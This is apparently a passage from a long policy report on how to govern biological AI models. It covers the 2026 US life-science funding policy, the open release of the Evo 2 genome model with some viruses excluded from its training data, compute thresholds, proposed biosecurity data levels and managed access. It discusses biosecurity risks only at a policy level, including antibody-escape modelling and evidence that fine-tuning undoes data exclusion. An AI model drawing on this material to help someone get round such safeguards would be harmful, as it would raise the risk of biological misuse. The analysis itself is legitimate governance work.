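The 2026 policy covers models in one short paragraph. "Purely computational" research "is not prohibited by this policy", even if it designs new pathogens, as long as no entity of concern takes part. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify a dangerous agent resulting from such research.

The term "entity of concern" covers research in a country of concern, and research outside the United States by a listed institution or person. The 2024 guidance ruled out funding for hazardous experiments in seven countries, including China, Russia and Iran, but the 2026 lists may differ. The ban on funding such partners applies to all life-science research, so the exception in the clause only keeps computational projects subject to it. Federal money can therefore fund a hazardous model built entirely in the United States but not a harmless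 one built with a laboratory in a listed country.

The policy's definition of life-science research includes genomics and bioinformatics, so a team seeking a federal grant to train a genome model would apparently have to attest that its project is not dangerous gain-of-function research. The attestation would be true, and would pass an audit, whatever the model might design, because the definition of such research requires work "with a biological agent", and a file of weights is not one.

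Under the same paragraph, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy is to convene an interagency group on biology and AI to "monitor advancements". The policy sets no deadline for the group, does not specify its membership and gives it no power over any model. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* goes further than the text, describing the group as a new oversight body that will review how people use and develop the technology.

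### From a model to a virus

The two policies lead to different results for a project that starts with computer modelling and moves on to laboratory work. Suppose a virology group trains a model to predict which changes to a respiratory virus would let it escape people's antibodies. The virus could cause a pandemic, and the group hopes to design vaccines that will still work after it mutates. A year later, the group applies for a federal grant to make and test some of the predicted variants.

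The model closely matches the example in the guidance for the 2024 policy. Under that policy, the university's panel could have assessed the model before training and might have advised the group to publish the paper but withhold the weights. The group could have skipped the assessment or ignored the advice without federal penalty. Making the variants would have been Category 2 research, because the virus has pandemic potential and the changes help it evade immunity. The department's reviewers would have asked whether a safer method, such as attaching the altered protein to a harmless carrier virus, could answer the same question equally well. If no safer method existed and they judged that the benefits justified the risks, the agency could have funded the work.

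Under the 2026 policy, the group can train the model with federal money once it has filed its attestation. The policy does not require anyone to ask what the model can do or who should receive the weights. But the agency cannot fund the laboratory proposal if there is a substantial risk that a variant would defeat existing immunity and cause serious harm. If reviewers see only a potential for that outcome, the proposal goes to the third-party body with a plan to redesign the experiment, and the government might then support only the version that uses the carrier virus.

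The newer policy is therefore stricter about the virus but looser about the model. This division is reasonable only if the same people always do both the modelling and the laboratory work. A group may instead publish its model's weights first, and anyone with a suitable laboratory can then try to make the variants. The 2026 policy requires universities with federal life-science money to watch for and report hazardous work that other funders pay for. Institutions with no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to do something similar, and people working in secret would not file attestations.

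### Whether models belong in the rules

The National Academies workshop took up this problem in April 2025, when the 2024 policy was still expected to take effect. The National Science Foundation funded the workshop, where 250 people from government, industry, universities and scientific publishing discussed how researchers should share in silico work. The National Academies published the participants' views but did not endorse them as recommendations.

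The best argument for leaving models out is that a computer file cannot infect anybody. Participants noted that turning a design into a harmful agent still usually takes specialised knowledge, money and a laboratory, and many described the step from digital to physical as complex. On this view, the government should regulate the point where a design becomes a real organism, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Leading AI executives and scientists asked Congress to make this screening mandatory in an open letter described by Nextgov. Screening would also reach people without federal grants, whom the 2026 policy mostly does not cover.

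The evidence of harm is weak for the same reason. Reviewers can test whether a model predicts antibody escape accurately, but it is much harder to show that the prediction would help an attacker, who would still have to grow and spread the virus. A rule based on such a guess could delay vaccine research for little benefit. Workshop participants also valued openness as a defence, since shared models and data help other scientists develop countermeasures.

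One practical objection is the burden on institutions. The biosafety staff whom Gillum and colleagues consulted were already struggling with rules for experiments they understood, and a panel of five life scientists may include nobody who can test a model. The 2026 penalties would make matters worse. If a university could lose five years of grants for failing to foresee what a model might do, its lawyers would probably advise against releasing any biological model.

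A general requirement to get the government's permission before publishing code or a model would also invite a First Amendment challenge, because scientists communicate with each other by publishing these things. This free speech argument is weaker against a grant condition, which a researcher can refuse along with the money. It does not apply to a university that decides for itself to hold something back, as proposed in section 6.2.2.

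Several other participants thought that computer models could enable capabilities equal to or greater than those the existing laboratory rules were written to control. People without deep expertise can also increasingly use design tools. The participants were especially concerned about general models, whose risks may not be visible from their stated purpose. A model that predicts protein function from new DNA sequences could be repurposed to engineer a harmful agent, much as a 3D printer can be used to make a gun. A rule based only on what developers intend to build would not cover this risk.

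The other reason to include models is timing. Although the workshop was about publication, many participants wanted review to start much earlier, because nobody can control a model or dataset after its release. They also worried that researchers turned away by one journal or website would use another. Early review would also leave time to exclude data from training, as Evo 2's developers did with some viruses for their open genome model.

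Participants mainly proposed sorting research into tiers. Low-risk models would be shared freely, and only those in a high-risk tier would need a fuller assessment and perhaps restrictions. Possible criteria included a model's predictive power, ease of use and potential for misuse. Some suggested "if-then" commitments, in which developers or funders agree in advance which control will follow if a model reaches a certain capability. The workshop did not settle where the thresholds should lie, and a majority of participants suggested that an expert working group should set them.

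Tiers would answer much of the objection about burden, because most biological models would never reach a panel. Weak evidence is a good reason to keep the top tier small, but not to leave it empty when a release is permanent. The 2024 wording would be a sensible start. An agency could require, as a condition of the grant, a pre-release assessment of any model that directly enables the design of a dangerous agent, and add general models only if tests showed the same ability. It could also exempt honest misjudgements from the five-year penalty, so that laboratories had less reason to hide their doubts. Another approach, examined in a later section, would restrict the most hazardous pathogen data and leave most models open. The 2026 policy must be reviewed at least every four years, so without an earlier revision its treatment of models could stand until July 2030.

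## Evo 2: an open genome model trained without some viruses

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Palo Alto, California, released the genome model Evo 2 on 19 February 2025. Anyone could download the weights, training data and code. Since nobody can withdraw published weights, the developers took their main precaution before training, by excluding viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the training data. Evo 2 is a good test of how far a developer can rely on this method, called data exclusion.

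### Predicting and writing DNA

DNA is a chain of nucleotides, chemical units that biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T. Evo 2 learned to predict the next letter from the letters before it, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* (2025), it was trained on over 9.3 trillion nucleotides from more than 128,000 genomes, including those of bacteria, plants and humans. The model can read up to a million letters at once, so it can connect a gene with a distant piece of DNA that switches it on or off.

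Researchers can use these predictions to judge a mutation. The model gives every sequence a probability, and the researcher compares the mutated sequence with the original:

score = log P(mutated sequence) − log P(original sequence)

A strongly negative score means the mutation makes the DNA unlike the natural DNA the model was trained on, often because such changes are harmful and evolution removes them. Arc Institute reported that the model was over 90% accurate in separating harmless mutations from potentially harmful ones in BRCA1, a gene in which some mutations raise the risk of breast cancer.

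The model can also write DNA by continuing a sequence that a user has started. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* pointed out that no laboratory had yet made and tested any of the generated genomes, and that many of the early tests might only measure how well the model remembered its training data. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026) later answered part of this criticism by reporting laboratory tests of 285 designs for a bacteriophage, a virus that infects only bacteria. Sixteen (5.6%) reproduced and stopped the target bacteria from growing. Doctors might one day use such phages against infections that resist antibiotics.

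### Private money, public staff and data

The developers have named only private support. Stanford HAI's *Generative AI Tool Marks a Milestone in Biology* (2025) says that a Hoffman-Yee grant paid for part of the work. HAI, Stanford's AI institute, awards these grants from a gift by the philanthropists Reid Hoffman and Michelle Yee. The chip company NVIDIA was a partner in the project, and the team trained the largest model on 2,048 NVIDIA processors, according to the company's *Understanding the Language of Life’s Biomolecules Across Evolution at a New Scale*. Neither Arc's announcement nor Stanford's mentions a federal grant.

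Public institutions contributed people and data. Two of the senior scientists, Patrick Hsu of UC Berkeley and Hani Goodarzi of UC San Francisco, are professors at public universities. A third, Brian Hie, teaches at Stanford, which is private. According to NVIDIA's model card (2025), the genomes came from open scientific databases, including one run by the US National Institutes of Health, so taxpayers helped pay for the data even if they did not pay for the training.

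HAI's large grants normally pass through Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, but the announcements do not mention what, if anything, that panel asked of the Evo team. Federal grant conditions might not have applied to the project, and the voluntary federal guidance on computer models was not due to take effect until that May. In practice, the developers decided for themselves how to release the model.

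### What the developers removed

The developers trained Evo 2 without viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, livestock and crops. They kept bacteriophages in the training data because these are harmless to human cells and useful in biotechnology.

Public descriptions of the exclusion vary in precision. Arc Institute first said the team had left out "pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms", which seems to include bacteria that cause disease. NVIDIA's description and Arc's later account mention only viruses. A funder who read only the first announcement might think the developers had removed more than they had, so release reviewers should ask for an exact list of what the developers excluded.

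Evo 2 has no mechanism for refusing dangerous requests, but it can provide little help with the viruses excluded from its training data. Their exclusion also makes the model less useful to virologists and vaccine researchers, who have good reasons to study those viruses.

Tina Hernandez-Boussard, a professor of medicine at Stanford, and members of her laboratory advised on responsible development. She also co-wrote the Evo 2 paper, as did Jaspreet Pannu and Madelena Ng, who had worked with her on a proposal for independent testing of biological models. The team therefore included people who knew the subject well, but they were assessing their own team's model, and the announcements do not describe an outside reviewer who could have stopped the release.

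### How they tested the exclusion

The developers tested the model on human viruses to compare its abilities with and without relevant training examples. One test measured how well it predicted the next nucleotide in the viruses' genomes. A model that has learned nothing about a sequence can do no better than assign each of the four nucleotides a 25% probability, so the closer its predictions are to 25%, the less it has learned. The developers also tested the model on other prediction tasks involving human viruses and prompted it to generate viral proteins.

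Arc Institute reports that the exclusion weakened both kinds of prediction. The sequences the model generated for proteins from disease-causing viruses were "effectively random". This is good evidence that the exclusion worked in the model as published. It also suggests that the model had not learned much about human viruses indirectly, from phages or the genomes of host animals.

However, later studies found that data exclusion is unreliable once other people can alter the weights, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes that it is not enough on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a more favourable finding, but only relative to defences that developers add after training, so exclusion can work better than those defences and still fail.

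A release decision depends more on how much money and skill someone would need to improve Evo 2's performance on human viruses than on how well it performed in February 2025. Arc's tests of the published model could not show how much would be needed. Before release, an independent team could have tested altered versions in a secure setting and told the developers whether excluding the viruses from training still limited what the model could do, without publishing how it had tried to get around the exclusion.

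### The open version of ESM3

The American company EvolutionaryScale had made a different choice in 2024 with ESM3, a model that designs proteins. Proteins carry out most of a cell's functions, and genes are the instructions for making them. The company published the weights of only the smallest version, ESM3-open, which has 1.4 billion parameters. It offered the larger versions, which have up to 98 billion, through its own servers.

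Its developers also excluded more from the open version, removing data on toxins as well as viruses, along with the model's ability to follow prompts about either. They could remove that ability because users can describe the protein they want with keywords, whereas Evo 2 takes only DNA letters and the name of an organism.

The important difference is that anyone who defeats the exclusion in ESM3-open gets a small model, while anyone who defeats the one in Evo 2 gets the best model Arc had. EvolutionaryScale also had a commercial reason to keep its larger models, so its decision does not show that a non-profit would have judged the risk in the same way. But Arc could have published the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 and waited a few months to decide about the main 40-billion-parameter version, which NVIDIA was already running as a hosted service.

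Both teams took more precautions than most. In *Announcing Expanded Biology AI Coverage* (2025), Villalobos and Atanasov surveyed over 360 biological models for the research group Epoch AI and found that fewer than 3% had any safeguards, although the most capable models tended to have more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites another analysis in which 61.5% of the tools rated as potentially dangerous were fully open. That analysis found no correlation between a tool's openness and its potential for misuse. If developers were basing release decisions on risk, the more dangerous tools should have been less open.

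### The case for publishing Evo 2

Hie said in Stanford Report's *Generative AI tool marks a milestone in biology* (2025) that the team "felt like we needed to share Evo 2 quickly" because it could help with human disease. Arc Institute reports that by the time the paper appeared in *Nature* in March 2026, the model had been downloaded more than 88,000 times from GitHub and more than 100,000 times from Hugging Face, and the training data more than 48,000 times. These figures count downloads rather than users.

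Some of the resulting research would have been difficult with a closed model. One group used Evo 2 to study how variants of a gene contribute to Alzheimer's risk, using patient data that a hospital might not be free to send to an outside company. Another group needed close access to Evo 2 to compress it into a much smaller model for studying how DNA folds inside a cell, which cut time and memory use by a factor of 500.

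Open weights can also help with safety. In *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026), researchers used the model's internal values to look for warning signs in metagenomic data (DNA from many organisms mixed in one sample). They chose Evo 2 partly because these values are accessible. A hosted service could also provide them, but only if its operator chose to.

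The developers can also point out that turning a sequence into a living virus takes laboratory work. Even when experts did this work for a phage with just 11 genes, about 94% of the designs failed. A virus dangerous to people would need many more properties, such as the ability to spread and to overcome immunity. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, found no published case of a new human pathogen designed by AI that worked in a laboratory.

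This argument is strong for Evo 2 in 2025 but weakens over time. According to the same review, better models and automated laboratories are expected to narrow the gap between a design and a physical organism, and the published weights will still be available when they do. A developer who relies on the difficulty of laboratory work is therefore predicting what equipment other people will have for as long as copies of the model exist.

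Some research would still have been possible under a closed release. Researchers who only want to score mutations or generate short sequences can do so through a website such as Arc's Evo Designer. Managed access to the weights could have served hospitals and university groups, though someone would have had to check every applicant, and scientists at little-known institutions might have waited longest. The greatest loss would probably have been unplanned uses, because applicants usually have to explain in advance how they will use the model.

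Given what Evo 2 could do, publishing it was reasonable, but the developers could have tested it better first. *Nature*'s reviewers spent about a year on the paper while the weights were already public. According to Stanford Report, feedback from outside users during that year helped the developers refine the tool. A delay of a few weeks for independent safety tests would have been short by comparison, and the results could still have affected the release.

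### The protein designers' commitments

Scientists who design proteins had already written voluntary rules for this situation. In October 2023, the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a meeting on AI safety that led to a public statement in 2024, Responsible AI x Biodesign. More than 100 senior scientists had signed it when UW Medicine published *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* (2024), including the Nobel laureate Frances Arnold and the geneticist George Church. The total later passed 170, according to the institute's *Responsible AI in Protein Science*.

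The statement's signatories promise to report worrying research practices and to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders for hazards. GeekWire reported that the statement also calls for safety and security reviews of new protein-design models before their release. The statement makes open access the default and allows limits only when a system presents "identified meaningful and unresolved risks".

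Under that wording, a university could not withhold a model just because somebody could imagine a misuse. The outcome also depends on the quality of the review, since a risk that nobody looked for will never be "identified". The scientists who build the model normally carry out the review or choose who does, and they have an interest in publishing. The statement binds its signatories but not their employers, and it carries no penalty.

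The promise about DNA orders is easier to check, because it depends on whether a laboratory uses a supplier that screens them. A follow-up meeting in January 2025 focused on similar practical measures. *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* sets out the meeting's recommendations, which include advice for funding bodies as well as scientists.

### A proposal for compulsory evaluation

In *AI and biosecurity* (*Science*, August 2024), Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues welcomed these promises but argued that governments should not depend on them. Scientists are under pressure to publish quickly, most model developers know little about biosecurity, and nobody has agreed on a standard way to assess the risk. The researchers noted that society does not leave the protection of human subjects or the handling of live Ebola virus to voluntary agreement.

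They proposed that the United States give a federal agency the power to have certain biological models independently evaluated before release. The agency could then require safety measures, such as restricting access or offering the model only through a programming interface. It would start by presuming that models should be open. Officials would set the thresholds for concern in advance, so developers would know which results would lead to restrictions. If a direct test would be dangerous, evaluators could use a harmless substitute.

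The rule would apply whoever paid for the model, so it would cover companies and also projects such as Evo 2 whose known funding is private. A rule that applied only in the United States would have covered a large part of the field at the time. Bloomfield and colleagues examined 59 publications on biological models and found that 58% had an author in the United States, as did 18 of the 20 models that used the most training compute.

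Bloomfield and colleagues also want screening of DNA orders to be compulsory, but they do not think it could replace such evaluations. No country legally required screening when they wrote, and they doubted it could catch every attempt. A check on the most capable models would provide some protection when screening fails.

One practical difficulty is deciding which models to check. The proposal covers only two groups. The first is models trained on very large amounts of biological data with very large computing resources, for example more than 10²⁶ operations. The second is models trained with less computing, but on especially sensitive data that is not widely available, such as new measurements linking a virus's genes to its ability to spread. Bloomfield and colleagues did not expect the models of 2024 to pose a substantial risk, and they wanted most researchers to be unaffected.

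The proposal, which three of Evo 2's authors had helped write, would probably not have required the model to be evaluated. Evo 2 used too little compute to meet the first criterion, and it would probably not have met the second because its developers took its data from public databases and left out the most worrying viruses. This may well be the right result for a model of Evo 2's ability, but the proposal would not have supplied the independent test of altered versions that the release lacked.

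### Evo 2 and the 10²³ threshold

US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, had set a much lower threshold. The general threshold was 10²⁶ operations, but the one for models trained primarily on biological sequences was only 10²³ (Federal Register, 2023). Both were interim figures that the Secretary of Commerce could change.

The earlier formula for training compute, C ≈ 6 × P × D, also gives an estimate for Evo 2, with each nucleotide counted as one token. Marrogi and McCarty, in *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* (2025), give the inputs for both sizes of the model. For the larger one:

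C ≈ 6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

| Model | Parameters | Training nucleotides | Estimated operations | Compared with 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 1 (2024) | 7 billion | 300 billion | 1.3 × 10²² | About one-eighth |
| Evo 2, smaller | 7 billion | 2.4 trillion | 1.0 × 10²³ | Almost exactly equal |
| Evo 2, larger | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 22 times as much |

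These figures are rough because the formula was made for standard language models and Evo 2 has a different internal design. They are too imprecise to show whether the smaller model was just above or just below the threshold. The larger model was far above it and would have crossed it after about 420 billion nucleotides, less than 5% of the way through training. Marrogi and McCarty estimate that the larger model used about twice as much compute as ESM3, which suggests that the largest ESM3 model also exceeded the threshold.

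The order told the Commerce Department to make companies whose models crossed the threshold report their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to get dangerous behaviour from the model. It did not require developers to get permission, so the government could have learned about Evo 2 in advance but could not have used this section to block it. It is uncertain who would have had to report, because the duty fell on "companies", while Arc is a non-profit institute and NVIDIA states that it neither owns nor developed the model.

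President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). Evo 2 came out 30 days later. Much of its training probably took place while the order was in force, but the duty to report under it had ended by the time of release.

The compute threshold was easy to apply but was a crude measure of danger. It would have treated Evo 2 the same whether or not the developers had excluded any viruses, and it would have missed a small model trained entirely on hazardous ones. Bloomfield and colleagues' second criterion addresses this because it is based on the training data, as does a later proposal to sort pathogen data into levels of risk. A low compute threshold could still help decide which developers should answer a few questions, with a full evaluation only for those whose answers cause concern.

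Arc Institute has said that future versions of the model will need further safety work as they become more capable. The federal funding policy of July 2026 did not restore a reporting duty for biological models, so Arc and its partners would decide how much of that work to finish before they publish the next set of weights.

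## Biosecurity data levels: a proposal to restrict data and leave most models open

Evo 2's developers could exclude viral genomes from their training data but not from public databases. In February 2026, legal scholar Doni Bloomfield of Fordham University, biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues proposed in *Science* that governments control the most hazardous pathogen data from the moment scientists produce it. Nearly all other biological data would stay open, and developers could publish most models with less worry. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, a longer paper by an overlapping team, gives the details.

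Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. In the longer paper's narrower account, researchers at a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering backed data controls to prevent harmful uses of AI, such as bioweapons development. They did not necessarily endorse each level of the framework.

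### The five levels

The scheme sorts data into biosecurity data levels (BDLs) by how much the data would probably add to an AI model's dangerous abilities. The name imitates laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales do not correspond.

| Level | Data covered, in general terms | Who could use them |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nearly all biological data | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect people, animals or plants | Users with managed access, whose downloads the provider logs and limits |
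| BDL-2 | Traits, such as the range of hosts, of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with an accredited identity |
| BDL-3 | Traits, such as ease of spread, of viruses likely to infect people | Users with approval for a particular purpose, in a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | Data that could teach a model what makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than the natural ones | Users who have passed screening beforehand, in a secure environment with the closest monitoring |

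At the top two levels, scientists could use the data only inside a trusted research environment. They could not take out the weights of a model trained on highly hazardous material, so a dataset's level would also partly determine how models trained on it could be released. Health researchers already work this way in systems such as OpenSAFELY in England, but those systems do not handle large AI training runs. Some other proposed safeguards are not ready either, such as hidden watermarks, which are hard to preserve when somebody edits the data.

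The lead scientist would propose a level before collecting any data, ideally with a simple official tool. A trained institutional or regional committee would check the level by a guaranteed deadline, and the scientist could appeal to an independent body. Congress would create a Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the rules and review the most worrying experiments. Bloomfield and Pannu's team want a new board because they think research funders and panels in the scientists' own institutions have a conflict of interest when they police work they support. They also want precise rules that name virus families, types of measurement and quantities of data, because committees have struggled with vague standards such as "reasonably anticipated".

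The rules would cover only new data, because nobody can recall files already copied. Much of the data that fits the BDL-1 description is already public and would stay public. The scheme can therefore do little about what models learn from today's databases, and its value depends on future datasets being considerably more useful to an attacker than current ones.

### Whether a few datasets carry most of the risk

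The scheme makes sense only if a small share of pathogen data accounts for most of the danger, if those data are expensive to produce, and if models trained without them are weaker in the relevant ways. In that case, someone who downloads an open model will have trouble getting the data needed to make it dangerous.

Bloomfield and Pannu's team expect the most danger from functional data, which record what a genetic change does, such as whether it helps a virus spread. Cells and bodies are so complex that these effects are hard to predict from genetic sequences alone, so researchers usually have to measure them.

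The team acknowledges that this is an assumption. Several models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will reproduce. If models can learn enough from large quantities of sequence data, the levels will need revision. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports that experts have similar doubts, since design methods often rely on unrelated or widely accessible data.

An experiment from October 2026 partly supports the proposal. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained protein models with different groups of viruses left out. In a mid-sized model, performance fell mainly on the virus families they had removed and changed little on the others. Restricting a narrow set of data could therefore have a narrow effect on what a model can do, as the proposal requires. But the experiment removed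 protein sequences, so it did not test the assumption behind the upper levels that functional data are more dangerous than sequences.

### Whether the data will stay expensive

Computing and programming skill are now widely available, while measuring what viruses do still takes laboratories and trained staff. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* describes the shortage of functional data as a barrier to better models. In the podcast *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, Bloomfield and Pannu note that most data in the high levels come from the United States, so US rules could cover much of the supply.

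This barrier may not last, because automated laboratories could make measurements much cheaper. A government with its own virologists can already produce data in secret, so the controls would work best against individuals and small groups. The team recommends that the board revise the rules regularly, which would keep them up to date but could not make data expensive to produce again.

Secrecy also hinders safety research. *The time window before biological AI spreads* points out that when only a model's developers can see its training data, outsiders cannot easily judge what the model might do. A data board would need to let independent evaluators into the secure environment as well as developers.

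### Whether models without the data are weaker

The proposal cites Evo 2 and ESM3, whose developers reported poorer results on viruses after excluding viral data. Maiwald and colleagues provide a better comparison because they trained otherwise identical models with and without viral proteins, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. In the larger models, exclusion reduced accuracy on all three types of prediction about viral proteins. Performance on other proteins hardly changed, and the effect on viruses grew with model size.

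Leaving out large amounts of data mostly did not cause a general loss of performance in these protein models, which eases one concern about excluding data. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) observes that the most competitive AI systems build on enormous general datasets, so such exclusions might have been expected to weaken a model everywhere.

However, one virus family accounted for most of the loss, and the tests measured predictive accuracy, not the ability to cause harm. Further training on the missing proteins also restored nearly all of the models' performance with a modest amount of computing. According to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a summary from the UK's AI Security Institute, whose staff took part in the study, developers have sometimes cited data exclusion to justify publishing weights. That justification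 is weak if the excluded data are easy to find.

Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the data. Their result favours data controls, since nobody can retrain a model on data they cannot get, but most of the relevant protein data are public. Two of the team, Aaron Maiwald and Oliver Crook, also helped write the data-level proposal, so an independent test would be useful. The team used Isambard-AI, a publicly funded British supercomputer, and withheld the weights, the filtered data and the fine-tuning code because of the risk. Other scientists can read the methods but would have to retrain the models to check the results.

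Pannu does not claim to know when AI might make a severe attack possible. She told Axios that people have repeatedly failed to predict AI's progress and that the worst outcomes are worth guarding against anyway. By itself, that argument could justify almost any restriction, but it is more convincing here because the proposal would leave almost all biological data unrestricted.

### Outbreaks and scientists in poorer countries

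The most serious practical objection concerns the first weeks of an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, applies the levels to early 2020. Data on how the new coronavirus entered human cells and escaped antibodies would probably have been BDL-3 or BDL-4. Scientists shared the first genome openly on 10 January 2020, and vaccine developers were choosing their designs before the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic in March.

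Bloomfield and Pannu's team anticipated this and would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a significant outbreak. The commentary argues that officials would find this exception hardest to use when they most needed it, because in January 2020 nobody knew how far the virus would spread and the expert panel might not have met yet. An automatic exception would be safer. Data could become open as soon as a public-health agency reported human cases of a new virus, and the panel could decide later whether to restrict new results again. This would release some hazardous data unnecessarily, but delaying vaccines in a real pandemic would probably do more harm.

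Outbreaks often start far from rich universities. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* notes that the WHO considers the sharing of pathogen genomes crucial for detecting epidemics and tracking drug resistance. Under the proposal, a small laboratory might provide virus samples and then have to apply to a foreign committee to use the results. Bloomfield and Pannu's team offer deadlines, appeals and a publicly funded computing platform for small laboratories, which would help. But the platform would be American and might charge usage fees, and the team do not say who would pay them for a clinic in a poorer country. Free access for laboratories that contribute samples would be fairer.

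### One dataset under a grant

Bloomfield and Pannu's team suggests that, rather than wait for Congress, funding agencies such as NIH write the first version of the rules themselves, as NIH once did for research on human subjects.

Suppose a university group asks a public funder to pay for measurements of how well human antibodies recognise thousands of variants of one viral protein. The virus belongs to a family that could cause a human pandemic, and the laboratory work has passed its own safety review. The group wants to publish all the data and a model that predicts how well antibodies will recognise untested variants.

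The group would first divide its results by level. Its software and general conclusions would be BDL-0, and any new genomes of natural viruses would be BDL-1. The antibody measurements would be BDL-4, because they concern escape from immunity in a virus family that could cause a human pandemic. The funder would have outside experts check this division, perhaps within 30 days, and would write the result into the grant agreement before the measurements began.

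The agreement could let the group publish its paper and software freely but require it to deposit the antibody measurements in a trusted research environment. The predictive model would stay there too, and other approved scientists could use it. If the group also wanted an open-weight release, it could train a second model without the restricted measurements and have it tested before publication. The funder should pay for storage and user checks after the grant ends, include the automatic outbreak exception, and review the levels every two years so that data do not stay restricted by default.

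Readers could no longer check the paper's main result by downloading a file, so some journals might refuse the paper. The funder could reduce the problem by giving the journal's reviewers access to the environment. But the funder could not restrict data from a company that made the same measurements with its own money, so Bloomfield and Pannu's team want a law that covers everyone.

### Managed access to the models themselves

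The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, published a different plan a month earlier, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026). It sorts models by how useful they would be to an attacker. The conditions for access depend on this and on whether users receive the full model or only send requests to a hosted one.

| Risk level | Example | Full model | Hosted model |
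|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A broad genome or protein model without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that designs immune-evading variants of a virus used in gene therapy | The same, with a reason for access | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | A model trained on high-risk pathogen genomes and validated with new measurements | The same, with a specific project that needs the model | The same, with a reason for access |

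The two plans would treat some models differently. At its launch, Evo 2 resembled the level 2 example in NTI's plan, which would have required people to register before downloading it. The data levels would have left it open because its developers had used public data.

For level 2, an institutional email address and a quick check of the institution might be enough. At level 3, the provider would also confirm the person's identity, for example by video call or official identification, and look for publications or other links to science. At level 4, it would examine grant documents and might contact a colleague who knew about the project. Carter and Butchello warn that measures of legitimacy often favour established, well-funded institutions, and one of their interviewees wanted a person rather than automated checks to assess the answers. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton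 (2026) propose three tiers of user checks inspired by rules against money laundering. They think filtering a model's outputs works poorly in biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new sequence will do.

Hosting a model can widen access, since users need neither powerful computers nor much programming skill, but someone has to pay for computing, lawyers and staff. Carter and Butchello give no total cost, but the small organisations they interviewed named hosting and legal fees as burdens. University groups with high staff turnover could struggle to maintain even simple registration. US national laboratories said they could manage it easily. But foreign scientists might not trust an American government service, and one interviewee warned that some researchers could fear funding cuts or intimidation if they revealed their interests.

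Academic promotion is another obstacle. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), also from the University of Virginia, argues that promotion committees have only recently begun to value open software and would give little credit for a managed release. A funder could change this by counting a well-run managed service as a research output when it judges the next application.

Few organisations have adopted managed access specifically for biosecurity. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, has committed to a managed platform for its biological AI tools. Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science set up tiered access to data and software from a study of weaknesses in DNA-order screening, but they announced it before NTI's plan appeared. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a hosted version of its protein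 model AlphaFold 3 but gives the weights only to academic users, partly for commercial reasons. In September 2026 NTI still called its plan a "proposed framework".

### What governments have done, and the Genesis Mission

No government or major funder appears to have adopted the data levels by early December 2026. Meanwhile, the US government is spending heavily on the kind of research the levels would cover. In November 2025, President Trump issued an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a programme to build AI for science from federal data. *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025) explains that the order could not by itself supply new money or legal powers.

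Much of the money came later, in July, when more than 15 agencies made the commitments described in the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). One project, Predicting Living Systems, will combine the country's "vast biological datasets" with AI models and automated laboratories. Another will use AI to detect biological threats and speed up the design of countermeasures. The announcement promises secure access to health records but sets no levels for pathogen data and no conditions for releasing the finished models. The federal life-science policy from the same month does not require a release review either.

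The programme is already building infrastructure that could support both proposals. The Department of Energy (DOE) gave four national laboratories $40 million for the American Science Cloud. According to AIP, a physics organisation, the cloud will host models and data and distribute them to researchers. Mark Skinner reports that the defence department plans to spend $30 million on the Digital Biosecurity Forge in the 2026 financial year, and a projected $150 million in the next. He describes the Forge as a computing environment developed with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. *AI and the Future of Medical Countermeasures to Protect Against Biological Threats* notes that the national laboratories can host AI training on sensitive or classified data.

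In July the DOE also chose 58 biological and environmental projects. According to the DOE Office of Science, their models and data will become part of the wider Genesis system. The department could use this step to assign a level to any new pathogen data and decide who may use each model, before the data or model leaves the laboratory that produced it.

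## NIH's pause on sharing models trained on human genomic data

NIH restricts some biological models to protect the people whose DNA is in the training data, whereas pathogen data controls limit what a model could help somebody do. Since March 2025, NIH has barred researchers from publishing generative models trained on human genomes from its protected databases, and has required them to delete the models when their projects end. NIH called the measure a temporary pause, but it still appears to be in force in December 2026.

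### What researchers may and may not do

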